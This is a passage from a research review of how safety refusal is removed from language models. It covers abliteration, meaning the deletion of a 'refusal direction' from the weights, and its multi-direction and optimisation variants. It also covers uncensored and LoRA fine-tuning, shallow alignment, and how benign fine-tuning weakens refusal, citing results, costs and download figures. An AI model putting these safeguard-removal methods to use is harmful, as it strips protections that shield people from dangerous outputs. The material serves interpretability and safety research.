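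Adding a direction had been tried before, and Arditi and colleagues said this half of the result didn't surprise them. Zou and colleagues had reported in 2023 that adding a "harmfulness" direction raised Vicuna 13B's refusal rate on harmless requests by 8 percentage points. Another team had extracted a refusal direction from multiple-choice answers that changed which options the model chose, but subtracting it did not stop the model from refusing in free text. Arditi and colleagues' contribution was to stop refusal in ordinary replies, across many models, and to build the change into the weights.

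### Why the two tests support a causal claim

A difference between two averages shows only a correlation. Harmful requests share many features, such as alarming vocabulary, and a direction could track one of them without contributing to refusal. In that case, removing the direction would not stop the model from refusing.

Removing $r$ tests whether it is only a by-product of refusal. If it were, the model should have kept refusing without it, but the model stopped refusing. The edit could also have damaged the model in some general way that broke refusal along with other things. The researchers' second intervention makes this unlikely, because it made the model refuse to recommend books, in fluent sentences and with an ethical reason, and general damage would not do that.

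The removal experiment is also needed, because adding the direction might trigger refusals by a route the model never normally uses. If that were the case, removing the direction would have left normal refusals in place. Removing it suppressed them, so the model does seem to use the direction when it refuses. In these experiments, $r$ was close to necessary for refusal, and adding enough of it was sufficient to cause refusal.

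The selection procedure makes the argument somewhat stronger. According to the preview, the researchers chose each direction only for how well removing it suppressed refusal, so it could have failed the test of whether it also causes refusals.

This evidence doesn't establish what the direction $r$ represents. It could represent refusal itself, or it could represent danger, with the model refusing any request it classifies as dangerous. In either case, removing $r$ would stop refusals and adding it would cause them. Arditi and colleagues say that they use the name "refusal direction" for convenience, and that the direction may represent harm, danger or something with no simple description.

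In earlier work, Zou and colleagues found that their harmfulness direction still accurately separated harmful from harmless requests after they attached jailbreak text, even though that text changed how often the model refused. So a model can represent a request as harmful and still answer it. This distinction hardly matters to someone who only wants fewer refusals, but it could matter for side effects. If abliteration weakens the model's representation of harm, the model might also assess risks differently when answering harmless requests.

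The tests also don't show that $r$ is the only direction involved. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) reports distinct directions for different kinds of refusal. The researchers who ran the tests also could not explain how a model computes the direction from the text of a request, or how later layers turn it into the words of a refusal.

### Why such a small edit can be enough

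Developers can spend months on a model's behaviour, yet someone else can undo an important part of it by removing one dimension out of thousands. This may be partly because of how the model learns to refuse. As the Olmo 3 figures showed, refusal comes mostly from training after pretraining. The preview cites research suggesting that this later training changes the weights rather little. It seems to build few new mechanisms and mostly adjust existing ones or nudge activations towards particular regions. A behaviour learned that way could depend on one adjustment.

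Young reviews other studies that fit this picture. One found that a model trained with DPO to be less toxic kept the ability to produce toxic text but had learned to bypass it. Another found that safety fine-tuning minimally changed the MLP weights, so that the model processed unsafe inputs differently from safe ones. If training leaves an ability in place and only keeps the model from using it, an edit needs only to undo that change. This mechanism underlies FailSpy's distinction between knowledge that a model refuses to provide and knowledge that it never had.

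These studies looked at particular models and training methods, so they don't show that all safety training is this shallow. There is also some evidence that when researchers disable one component of a model, later layers can partly compensate for it. A model that compensated strongly would keep more of its refusals after the same edit, but Young did not measure this effect.

### What later methods assume

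Developers have since produced many variants. Young reviews them according to what they assume about refusal.

Most variants are based on the assumptions that refusal depends on a single direction and that the basic edit removes more than refusal, so they are designed to change less. In the toy example, the edit moves the average harmless request's score along $r$ from 0.6 to zero, so it also changes the model's response to ordinary requests. In one experiment on a model with a different architecture, setting the score to zero produced nonsense, while a version that allowed for a non-zero starting point kept the text coherent. Another variant leaves the part of $r$ that overlaps with the average harmless activation unchanged in the model, on the assumption that ordinary behaviour needs it.

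The basic edit also shrinks activations, from a length of about 5.4 to 2.8 in the toy example. Norm-preserving variants restore the original size of each row of the weight matrix, on the assumption that later layers depend on the sizes used in training. But rescaling the rows separately can put back a little of the direction that the edit removed. Young considers the evidence for these refinements thin. Most of it comes from blog posts, and the two preprints in this group tested no model larger than 14 billion parameters.

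Other methods use several directions because they assume that different kinds of request trigger refusal in different ways. If requests about weapons and requests about self-harm trigger refusal along different directions, the average of those directions may represent neither well. One method sorts the activations for harmful requests into clusters and takes a direction from each. With a single cluster, this is the same as difference in means. Petrov extracted a separate direction for each category of harmful request. Another group of researchers described refusal as a cone, a range of directions that each affect refusal.

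Removing more directions also removes more of what the model can represent, so removing several is justified only if refusal is spread out enough to outweigh that loss. The existence of several refusal directions doesn't establish this, because removing one may be enough if they all act through a shared mechanism.

Arbitrary-Rank Ablation (ARA) uses optimisation to edit a model's weight matrices, without looking for a refusal direction. For each matrix it edits, it searches for a change that makes the outputs for harmful requests resemble those for harmless ones, while keeping the outputs for harmless requests the same. It assumes only that the difference between refusing and answering appears in those outputs. In an earlier study, the weights critical to safety made up about 3% of a model's parameters, so a fairly small change could plausibly remove refusal. However, an edit fitted closely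 to a set of example requests may work less well on other kinds of requests.

ARA's developer reported that older methods often fail on the latest models and that ARA does not. Young compared earlier and later releases of the same models, and the results supported this claim in two of five pairs. The comparison used only one ARA run per model.

Another approach also removes a single direction, but tries to isolate the part of the signal that later layers use and ignore whatever merely accompanies it. So far this has removed little refusal. By its developer's own measurements, Qwen3.5-4B still refused 78% of a set of harmful requests afterwards, compared with 6% when the ordinary difference-in-means direction was removed. Either the method misses part of the signal that matters, or the ordinary direction works for reasons that this approach leaves out.

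Young warns against inferring how refusal works from which method removes the most of it. The methods assume different things about refusal, but they also differ in how large a change they make, what they optimise and how many possibilities they search through, so one can remove more refusal than another even if its assumption is wrong.

### How the edit differs from fine-tuning

The basic form of abliteration runs the model on two sets of requests, a few hundred in all, then edits each matrix with a single calculation. It requires no training or example answers, whereas fine-tuning repeatedly adjusts the weights to make example answers more probable.

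Abliteration is fast. In Young's 2025 comparison, which used models of 7 to 14 billion parameters, the quickest tool took about two minutes. Another tool tests many versions of the edit to find those that leave few refusals while changing ordinary replies as little as possible. It took between about half an hour and two hours.

Fine-tuning can alter any weights the trainer chooses, and it moves the model towards whatever the example answers contain, including their style, opinions and mistakes. Hartford relied on this when he removed moralising answers as well as refusals from his training data. The basic abliteration edit, by contrast, uses no example answers. It leaves the weights that read from the residual stream unchanged, and it changes the matrices that write to the stream only along $r$. The change to each matrix is therefore rank-one, which means it is one column of numbers multiplied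 by one row, however large the matrix.

A small change to the weights can cause a large change in behaviour. Every later layer receives the altered stream, so even layers with unedited weights may compute something different. The basic edit differs from fine-tuning because it is calculated from a measured direction, while fine-tuning learns its changes from answers. The size of the change doesn't reliably distinguish the two approaches, because some common kinds of fine-tuning are also restricted to low-rank changes.

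ARA falls between them. Like training, it adjusts numbers step by step to reduce an error, but it works on one matrix at a time and targets that matrix's output rather than a written reply. It counts as abliteration under the definition used here because it doesn't retrain the whole model on text.

Arditi and colleagues described their edit as simpler and more efficient than fine-tuning. In a later comment on *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction*, one of the project's supervisors recalled thinking that this would make little practical difference, because fine-tuning was already a cheap way to remove refusals and anyone who really wanted a model without them would have used it. The supervisor then wrote, "I was wrong on that one". By then, about 5,000 models on Hugging Face had "abliterated" in their names, and three of them had more than 100,000 downloads. The supervisor guessed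 that people with little computing power valued the lower cost, and that other developers had made the method easy to use by writing good software and tutorials.

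## Whether refusal is a single direction

Arditi and colleagues titled their paper *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. As an account of how models refuse, the title combines three claims:

- Activations for harmful and harmless requests separate along a direction.
- Removing that direction stops refusals, and adding it causes them.
- The direction is all one needs to explain refusal.

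Abliteration requires only that one direction separates the model's activations on harmful prompts from those on harmless prompts, and that removing this direction reduces refusals. A model could meet both conditions and still represent refusal in a more complicated way.

### Harmfulness and refusal

The separation is easy to reproduce. *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (2026) found stable harm directions with each of three methods, using only 100 labelled examples of each kind of request.

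But a direction that separates harmful from harmless requests might not control refusal. Foo and Lee (2026), in *Causal Localization of the Refusal Direction in Audio Language Models*, studied chat models that accept speech. In one model, a single direction separated the two kinds of request almost perfectly at every layer tested. Removing it at an early layer barely changed how strongly the model leaned towards refusing, while removing it at a middle layer had about 70 times the effect.

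A separating direction can also represent different things depending on where in the prompt researchers measure it. Arditi and colleagues usually measured it at the last token of the whole prompt. In many chat formats, this comes slightly after the user's last word because the software adds a few tokens to mark the end of the user's turn. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compared the two positions using harmful requests that models had answered and harmless requests they had refused. The answered harmful requests lay closer to other harmful requests at the user's last token, but closer to other answered requests at the end of the prompt. The refused harmless requests followed the same pattern, so the earlier position reflects harmfulness and the later one reflects whether the model is about to refuse.

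Each position yields its own difference in means, and the two directions are nearly unrelated. In Llama 2, Zhao and colleagues measured a cosine similarity of about 0.1, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. Yet adding either direction makes a model refuse harmless requests. To tell their effects apart, the researchers followed each request with a question about whether the prompt could cause harm, which the model had to answer with "Certainly" or "No". The model answered "No" for a request about baking a cake. Adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "Certainly", but adding the refusal direction generally left it as "No".

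The "Certainly" result is more informative, because a direction that only made the model decline would push it towards "No". The harmfulness direction must therefore do something else. The unchanged "No" is weaker evidence that the refusal direction does not change the model's judgement, because that direction also promotes words like "No". In a reply under the post *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately*, an author said that without the two fixed answers, the outputs could be mixed and the model might decline to answer the question at all.

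In *HARC*, Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) found the same separation between harmfulness and refusal in five model families, but not at every depth. In Llama 3.1 8B, the two directions were most alike a little over a third of the way through the layers and nearly perpendicular towards the end. Developers often take the refusal direction for abliteration from the middle layers, where it may combine recognition of harm with the decision to refuse. This fits Arditi and colleagues' warning that their refusal direction might represent harm or danger.

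### Removing one direction or several

Removing the difference-in-means direction suppressed refusal in all 13 original models, but Piras, Mura and colleagues (2025) got much less consistent results. In *SOM Directions are Better than One*, they tested eight models on 159 harmful requests and used a separate model to count harmful answers. The table gives their results for five of the eight models.

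| Model | No edit | Difference in means | One optimised direction | Best set of two to seven directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 12.5% | 88.1% | 89.3% | 93.7% |
| Qwen 14B | 45.6% | 74.8% | 45.9% | 91.8% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 7.2% | 38.9% | 91.8% | 96.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0% | 15.1% | 32.1% | 88.1% |
| Llama 2 7B | 0% | 0% | 1.3% | 59.1% |

The "optimised" column uses a method from *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues, 2025). The method adjusts a direction step by step, rather than averaging activations, until removing it makes the model answer harmful requests but leaves ordinary replies unchanged, and adding it makes the model refuse harmless requests. In Gemma 2 9B this closed most of the gap, so the problem there was a poor estimate of the direction rather than too few directions. In the two Llama models, neither single-direction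 method came close to the results for several directions.

Piras and colleagues got their sets of directions from a self-organising map, a grid of 16 points that training spreads over the region where the activations for harmful requests lie, keeping neighbouring grid points near each other. Subtracting the average harmless activation from each point gives 16 directions. A map with only one point settles near the average of the harmful activations, so difference in means is a special case of the method. The resulting directions were distinct but not perpendicular, and many were similar. Piras and colleagues concluded that refusal occupies an extended region of activation space and that any one direction captures only part of it.

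Some of the improvement may come from the selection process, which tested up to 512 combinations of directions on a separate set of harmful requests and kept the best. The difference-in-means direction had no comparable search. The gains also levelled off. In Llama 3 8B, 82% of answers were harmful with two directions, and five more directions added only six percentage points.

### Concept cones

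Wollschläger and colleagues also looked for whole families of refusal directions. They started with several perpendicular vectors $b_1, \dots, b_N$ and considered every direction one can make by adding them in non-negative amounts:

$$\left\{\, \lambda_1 b_1 + \dots + \lambda_N b_N \;:\; \lambda_i \ge 0 \,\right\}, \quad \text{leaving out zero}.$$

If every direction in this set can both suppress and induce refusal, the set is a concept cone for refusal. A one-dimensional cone is a single direction. The researchers found cones of up to five dimensions in all the models they tested, from the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families. They checked each cone by drawing 256 directions from it at random. More of the sampled directions failed as the number of dimensions rose, especially in the smaller Qwen models.

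Perpendicular directions can still depend on each other, because later layers can mix them. In Gemma 2 2B, the researchers found a working refusal direction perpendicular to the difference in means, but removing either one weakened the other in later layers. They therefore defined a stricter criterion, calling two directions "representationally independent" if removing one doesn't change how strongly the activations point along the other at any layer.

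Several directions passed, although each suppressed less refusal than the one before. When the researchers removed these directions together in Gemma 2 2B, each addition increased the number of harmful answers, and removing four or more produced more harmful answers than removing the difference-in-means direction. Combining difference-in-means directions from different layers did not produce a similar increase. This is their best evidence that refusal has more than one mechanism, but the combined test covered only one small model. They had also optimised all the directions towards the same example answers, which they generated using the difference-in-means direction.

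### The case for one-dimensional control

Two later papers accept that models have many refusal directions but find that these mostly do the same thing.

*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* covers 11 categories of request that a model might decline, including hate speech, incomplete questions and requests that treat the model as a person. The researchers extracted a direction for each category in three models. In Gemma 2 9B, most pairs of directions had cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6, and some were almost perpendicular. But adding any one of the 11 directions made Gemma refuse at least 92% of harmful requests and 93% of harmless ones. The choice of direction mainly changed the wording of the refusals. The direction for requests that treat the model as a person produced refusals emphasizing that it isn't human, and the direction for incomplete questions produced brief expressions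 of confusion.

When a model refuses nearly everything, its refusal rates can't differ much, so this similarity is partly a ceiling effect. The researchers also tried weaker settings and saw refusals of harmful and harmless requests rise together for every direction, though more slowly for some categories. They then used sparse autoencoders, networks that break an activation into simpler features, and found a core of features common to many kinds of refusal and others specific to one style or subject. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) gives a similar example, in which one direction made a model cite a lack of knowledge as its reason for refusing and another made it cite safety.

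Removing the directions gave less uniform results than adding them. On a pooled test, removing any one direction turned fewer than a fifth of refusals into answers for most of the 11 directions. Removing a single direction derived from a mixture of all the categories turned 87% of refusals into answers in Qwen, 70% in Llama 3 and 81% in Gemma 2. This suggests that one direction can be enough if the example requests are varied, and that directions from narrow sets of examples may fail for reasons unrelated to the number of dimensions.

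Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026), in *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, directly measured how many directions are needed to control refusal. They define a behaviour's steering dimensionality as the smallest number of directions that can reliably induce and suppress it, with little improvement from adding more. For safety refusals in Qwen2.5 3B and Llama 3.1 8B, that number was one. Different extraction methods gave different directions, which worked about equally well.

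Refusals that came from an instruction behaved differently. The researchers told the models to decline every request, then tried to remove that behaviour using up to five directions. This failed in both Llama and Qwen, and it made Qwen's replies incoherent. Removing the safety direction also had little effect. One explanation is that following an instruction to refuse may use different mechanisms from refusing because of safety training. An abliterated model might therefore still refuse if its system prompt tells it to.

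### Why many directions can share one control

The toy model used earlier to explain abliteration shows how both sets of findings can be true. Its refusal direction was $r$ = (0.6, 0.8), and the average harmful request, (4, 4), scored 5.6 along it. If the model refuses whenever a request's score is above 4, then only that one number determines refusal.

Removing the direction (1, 0) instead of $r$ changes the activation to (0, 4), which scores 3.2, so the model answers. Removing (0, 1) leaves (4, 0), which scores 2.4, and the model answers again. Removing any direction between these two also makes the model answer. Adding enough of any of them to a harmless request would cause a refusal, because each points partly along $r$. A researcher would therefore find a two-dimensional concept cone in a model whose refusals depend on a single direction.

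If the threshold were 3 instead of 4, removing (1, 0) alone would fail but removing both directions would succeed. So even if removing several directions works better than removing one, that doesn't prove there are several controls. The independence test rules out one direction acting through another, but both could still contribute to the same later decision. Young cites a study of Llama 3 8B in which one dominant direction governed refusal and smaller ones, such as one for role-play, modified it.

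Language models have dozens of layers, and nobody has shown that every layer reads refusal from the same direction. The results for Llama 2 suggest that some models may have no single direction that works in every layer, or that current methods can't find it.

*Beyond a Single Direction* (2026) reports that in models that write out their reasoning, both the residual stream and the written reasoning carry the refusal. Changing the activations had less effect when the researchers kept the original reasoning text than when they let the model generate it again. This may be less of a problem for abliteration, because an abliterated model writes all its reasoning with the edited weights.

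### Spoken requests

Many models that accept speech consist of a text chat model and a component that converts sound into vectors for it. Foo and Lee asked whether such models use the text model's refusal direction when the request is spoken. They gave five of them synthetic recordings of harmful requests and harmless ones on the same subjects. They measured each model's tendency to refuse by how strongly it favoured first words such as "Sorry" over words such as "Sure".

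In Qwen2.5-Omni, this margin averaged 6.9 for harmful requests. Removing the direction at one middle layer of the text model lowered it by 7.1, while removing a direction where the speech enters lowered it by only 0.01. A direction derived from written requests had 99% of the effect of one derived from recordings. So in this model at least, spoken and written requests seem to trigger refusal in much the same way.

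The other models showed a similar drop in the text layers, but often kept refusing. Removing the direction turned 75% of Qwen2.5-Omni's refusals into harmful answers, 49% of Voxtral's, 10% of Ultravox's and none of DeSTA2.5's. Ultravox and DeSTA2.5 started with larger margins, so the same drop may have left them inclined to refuse. Foo and Lee removed the direction at one layer at a time, whereas full abliteration removes it at every layer, so these figures probably understate abliteration's effect.

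The recordings were word-for-word readings of written prompts, and the models may have transcribed them internally before evaluating them. Part of the measured direction also reflected phrasing. When Foo and Lee used more naturally worded harmless requests for comparison, the drop in Qwen2.5-Omni shrank from 7.1 to 1.8. The finding therefore extends to speech processed by a text model, but it is weak evidence about models that learn to refuse directly from sound or images.

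### What abliteration leaves in place

An abliterated model may still recognise harm. If recognition and refusal are separate, the model could label a request dangerous when asked and still carry it out.

*Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) reports that removing the refusal direction from Olmo 3 7B cut refusals on the test requests from 25% to zero. The model's score on moral judgements hardly changed (0.73 against 0.75), and a simple classifier could still identify moral content from the activations without error. The judgement score is the stronger evidence, since a classifier can find information that the model doesn't use.

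Reblitz-Richardson also swapped parts of the activations between 42 matched pairs of requests to see which parts affected refusal and which affected moral judgement. Refusal responded to little more than a single harm direction, while moral judgement drew on much more. This would explain why the edit could remove refusal without removing moral judgement. In Llama 3.1 8B, however, refusal seemed to draw on broader moral content, so the same edit might be less selective there.

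Other experiments also suggest that a model can recognize harm without refusing. In *Knowing without Acting* (2026), strengthening a model's recognition of harm usually made it refuse instructions, but even a very large increase did not cause refusals without the attention heads that carry the refusal signal. Zhao and colleagues report that models also largely keep their ability to recognize harm after fine-tuning that removes refusal.

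Edits that remove more directions could be less selective. When Piras and colleagues removed seven directions from Llama 2 7B, the distance between its average activations for harmful and harmless requests fell from 8.8 to 2.2. They didn't test whether the model could still tell the two kinds of request apart when asked, so the result from Olmo 3 may not hold for every model labelled abliterated.

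## How uncensored fine-tuning removes refusal

Unlike abliteration, fine-tuning changes refusal by training the model on example answers, so its effect depends on those answers. Some people have trained base models on instruction data with the refusals removed. Others have trained safety-tuned models on compliant answers to harmful requests. Training a safety-tuned model on harmless data for an unrelated purpose can also weaken refusal by accident.

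### What one example does

Each training example pairs a request $x$ with an answer $y$, which is a sequence of tokens $y_1, y_2, \dots$. The training software computes

$$L = -\sum_t \log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

where $p$ is the probability the model gives to each token of the answer after the request and the earlier tokens, $y_{<t}$. It then adjusts the weights slightly to reduce $L$, which makes the example answer more probable.

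Suppose a safety-tuned model begins its reply to a request with "Sorry" 95% of the time and with "Sure" 1% of the time. If the example answer begins with "Sure", that token adds −log 0.01, or about 4.6, to $L$. A later token with a probability of 0.9 adds only about 0.1. Training pushes up the model's score for each of these tokens in proportion to 1 − $p$, so the push is about ten times stronger for "Sure" than for the later token. The probabilities of all first tokens add to one, so as "Sure" becomes more likely, the other openings, including "Sorry", lose probability overall.

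The model uses the same weights for every request, so fine-tuning can also affect its responses to requests that aren't in the training data. Researchers have to test how far this effect extends.

### Training data without refusals

Hartford used the first approach to make his 2023 models. *Comparing two training datasets using sqlite-utils* (Willison, 2023) describes the original WizardLM as a version of Meta's LLaMA fine-tuned on 70,000 pairs of instructions and answers. One refusal Hartford found in that data was a reply to a word puzzle about a spy who hides a message in a list of quotations. The reason given was that espionage is illegal and unethical. He argued that a model learns from such examples when and how to refuse, and how to word the refusal. This example would also teach over-refusal, since the puzzle is harmless.

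Hartford retrained the base model on the filtered data rather than altering a finished chat model, so the resulting model had much less opportunity to learn to refuse. He reported that it was "much more compliant" but gave no refusal rates.

A filter has to be fairly thorough, because a model can learn to refuse from a small number of examples. The 256 safety examples in Kim and Kim's experiment were enough to make Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B refuse nearly all the harmful requests in AdvBench, a public test set. On a harder benchmark, the same models complied 20–32% of the time. A few hundred overlooked refusals would be a much smaller share of Hartford's dataset, so they might have less effect there.

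### Compliant answers to harmful requests

In the second approach, the trainer starts with a model that already refuses and trains it on examples of compliance. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, tested how many examples this takes. They fine-tuned Meta's Llama 2 7B chat model and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed model that customers could train through OpenAI's service. They then gave the models 330 harmful requests that were not in the training examples, covering 11 uses that Meta or OpenAI prohibited. GPT-4 scored each reply from 1 to 5, and the table shows the share that scored 5, the most harmful.

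| Model | Before training | 10 examples | 50 examples | 100 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 1.8% | 88.8% | 87.0% | 91.8% |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 0.3% | 50.0% | 80.3% | 80.0% |

The ten-example run on GPT-3.5 cost less than 20 cents. The researchers gave the models a standing instruction to carry out every request, but they used it both before and after training, so it doesn't explain the difference. The training and test requests did not overlap, so the models had learned to comply more generally rather than memorising the answers.

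Adding refusals to the data had the opposite effect. When GPT-3.5 was fine-tuned on 100 harmful examples alone, 91.8% of its replies received the highest harmfulness score. That figure fell to 72.1% when the researchers mixed in 10 examples of refusal, and to 23.0% with 100. This would be expected if the two kinds of examples push the same probabilities in opposite directions. Even with the added refusals, the model remained much less safe than before fine-tuning.

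Also in 2023, Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish, in *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B*, showed that removing refusal from a large model was cheap. Their target was the most capable open-weight model at the time of its release. They used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves each original weight matrix $W$ unchanged and learns a small correction to it. The matrix's output becomes

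$$Wx + BAx,$$

where $x$ is now the vector entering the matrix, and $A$ and $B$ are long, thin matrices. If $W$ has 8,000 rows and 8,000 columns, it contains 64 million numbers. A correction of rank 10 contains 160,000, or 0.25% as many. Like the basic abliteration edit, the correction is low-rank.

The original model refused 744 of 783 harmful requests (95%), and the fine-tuned one refused 5 (0.6%). When the researchers added requests about copyright, which their training data had not covered, the fine-tuned model's overall refusal rate rose to only 1.9%. They used one GPU and spent less than $200, including the cost of generating the data. The model's scores on two general benchmarks rose by about one percentage point each, so it hadn't stopped refusing just because it could no longer write sensible replies. The refusal count doesn't measure how useful the harmful answers were, however.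 The team did not release the model or its training data.

### Shallow alignment

One explanation for these results is that safety training mainly shapes the first few words of an answer. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, call this "shallow safety alignment". The probability of a harmful answer is the probability of its first token multiplied by the probability of everything that follows:

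$$p(y \mid x) = p(y_1 \mid x) \times p(y_{>1} \mid x, y_1).$$

Suppose a base model has a 0.5 probability of starting an answer a certain way and, once it has, a 0.8 probability of finishing it, so the whole answer has a probability of 0.4. If training reduces the first probability to 0.001 and leaves the second unchanged, the probability of the whole answer falls to 0.0008. The model now almost never gives the answer, but if something makes it start that way, it is as likely as before to finish.

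The researchers first tested whether opening a reply with a refusal is enough to make the rest of it safe. The Llama 2 7B base model normally gave harmful answers to 68.6% of test requests. When the researchers began its reply with "I apologize, but I cannot", the rate fell to 2.1%. For Google's Gemma 7B base model, it fell from 85.4% to 1.0%. A base model has learned from ordinary text that people who decline a request rarely then do what they were asked. Safety training could therefore work just by making such openings likely.

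To test this, the researchers compared chat models with their base versions at each token of a set of harmful answers. They measured the difference between the two models' predictions with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical. The divergence was much larger over the first few tokens than later. When given the first 5 tokens of a harmful answer, the Llama 2 chat model, which otherwise almost always refused, produced harmful content 42% of the time. This rose to 57% with the first 40 tokens.

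There are plausible reasons for training to have this effect. In human-written examples, responses almost never start to help with a harmful request and then refuse. In reinforcement learning, a model that reliably opens with a refusal seldom produces the beginning of a harmful answer, so training can rarely penalise what comes next. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) proves that, under the assumption that text tends to continue as it began, supervised fine-tuning and DPO change mainly the early tokens and leave later predictions close to the base model's.

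If safety training mainly affects the first few tokens of a response, removing it should change those tokens most. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned the Llama 2 chat model on 100 harmful examples and found that the losses and gradients were largest at the first few tokens, as in the "Sure" example. After six weight updates, the rate of harmful answers had risen from 1.5% to 87.9%.

They then repeated the training with a penalty that kept the model's predictions for the first five tokens of a response close to the original model's and only weakly constrained the rest. The resulting model gave harmful answers in 4.6% of cases, compared with 88.9% after ordinary training. For a Gemma chat model, the figures were 1.9% and 81.6%. Models trained with the penalty learned harmless tasks almost as well as those trained without it, which suggests that it didn't work just by preventing learning. This experiment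 is the best evidence that changes to the opening of a response cause the loss of refusal. A company can impose such a penalty on a fine-tuning service it runs, but someone who has the weights can leave it out.

The account has limits. The models were small and dated from early 2024 or before. Over 96% of their refusals began with one or two stock phrases, which newer models use much less. Models can also learn to refuse from explanations alone, as in Kim and Kim's experiment, although explanations of why something is illegal also have a distinctive opening.

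A model's activations can also carry information about harm far beyond the opening of an answer, even if its choice of words there hardly reflects it. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports an experiment that inserted the tokens that normally mark the start of the assistant's turn into a partly written answer. The activations at those tokens separated harmful from harmless answers, and more clearly the later the tokens were inserted. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of research on safety evaluation, concludes that the evidence supports a localised refusal mechanism in some models, but doesn't establish that later training affects only style or that safety as a whole is a filter added to an otherwise unchanged model.

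### Harmless data that weakens refusal

In their 2023 study, Qi and colleagues also trained the two chat models on Alpaca and Dolly, two collections of everyday instructions that aren't meant to encourage harm. After training on Alpaca, the share of replies that received the highest harmfulness score rose from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 and from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama 2. After training on Dolly, it rose from 4.5% to 23.9% for GPT-3.5 and from 0.6% to 12.1% for Llama 2. These increases are smaller than those from harmful examples, but a company could cause them without noticing while training a better customer-service bot.

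Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) studied the problem on a much larger scale in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*. They made 138 fine-tuned versions of eight chat models with 8 to 32 billion parameters, using five datasets. Alpaca, Dolly and Code-Alpaca contain varied instructions, which in Code-Alpaca are programming requests. GSM8K and MedQA each cover a single task, math word problems in GSM8K and medical exam questions in MedQA.

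They trained 120 of the versions with LoRA, using every model and dataset. They trained the other 18 by adjusting all the weights of two models on the three instruction datasets. They ran each combination with three random seeds, which control chance elements of training such as the order of examples. A separate model then judged whether each version complied with 288 harmful requests. The table gives the lowest and highest compliance rates across the three seeds for the LoRA versions.

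| Model | Before | Alpaca | Dolly | Code-Alpaca | GSM8K | MedQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.7% | 34.4–59.0% | 34.0–57.6% | 35.8–42.7% | 0.3% | 1.0–1.4% |
| Qwen3 8B | 3.1% | 24.7–26.4% | 24.7–32.3% | 23.3–33.7% | 2.8–3.5% | 1.4–3.8% |
| Ministral 8B | 24.3% | 63.5–67.7% | 46.2–51.7% | 77.4–91.7% | 21.9–25.0% | 22.6–28.1% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 7.3% | 18.1–23.6% | 9.7–18.1% | 13.9–15.3% | 4.5–5.9% | 1.7–4.2% |
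| OLMo 2 13B | 1.0% | 19.4–29.2% | 29.2–47.6% | 6.9–11.8% | 24.3–35.8% | 0.3% |
| Qwen3 14B | 1.4% | 16.3–24.0% | 11.1–19.1% | 10.1–35.8% | 0.7–1.7% | 1.0–1.4% |
| Qwen3 32B | 2.1% | 13.2–21.9% | 16.3–21.9% | 13.9–16.7% | 0.3–1.0% | 0.3–0.7% |
| Qwen3 30B-A3B | 0.7% | 16.7–21.9% | 11.1–17.4% | 18.1–20.5% | 1.0–2.1% | 0.3–2.8% |

The researchers counted refusal as weakened if compliance rose by at least 10 percentage points, which happened in 84 of the 138 versions. In the first seven models, Alpaca weakened refusal in all 21 LoRA runs, Dolly in 18 and Code-Alpaca in 15, with median increases in compliance of 22, 22 and 15 points respectively. The single-task datasets usually changed compliance by only a few points, but GSM8K raised it by 23 to 35 points in OLMo 2. A dataset's effect on a particular model therefore can't be reliably predicted from its type or from whether it is harmless.

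Fine-tuning all the weights weakened refusal more than LoRA did. Compliance rose to 53.5–84.4% in Llama 3.1 8B and 40.6–70.8% in Qwen3 8B.

Compliance also varied with the random seed. For the same model and dataset, the highest and lowest rates typically differed by 5 percentage points, but they differed by 26 for Qwen3 14B trained on Code-Alpaca, which complied with 10.1%, 13.2% or 35.8% of harmful requests. In 4 of the 40 LoRA combinations of model and dataset, training counted as weakening refusal with some seeds but not with others. One training run is therefore weak evidence about a dataset. The same applies to most published uncensored models, because their makers usually release a single run.

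### Harmfulness stays decodable

Qi and colleagues suggested in 2023 that a model might lose its refusals because it forgets its safety training, or because training for helpfulness conflicts with that safety training. If forgetting erased the difference between harmful and harmless requests, that difference should disappear from the model's activations. Cao and colleagues tested this with linear probes, simple classifiers that use a weighted sum of the activations. They fitted the probes on each original model and applied them unchanged to its fine-tuned versions. New probes could have found the difference even if fine-tuning had changed how the model stored it.

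The probes read activations at the two positions that Zhao and colleagues had compared, the last token of the user's request and the last token before the answer. At the end of the request, the probes still separated harmful from harmless requests almost perfectly in all 138 versions, even the Ministral version that complied with 91.7% of harmful requests. The gap between the two groups' scores, relative to their spread, was 97–113% of its original size.

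Just before the answer, versions with weakened refusal kept a median of 38% of the gap, compared with 87% for the others. The gap shrank because harmful requests moved towards the harmless ones, which stayed where they were. It tended to be smaller in versions whose compliance had risen more. Individual requests followed the same pattern. On a scale where the original model's average harmless request scores 0 and its average harmful one scores 1, the requests that a weakened model answered had a median score of 0.39 just before the answer, compared with 0.62 for those it still refused. At the end of the request, the answered ones scored 0.95.

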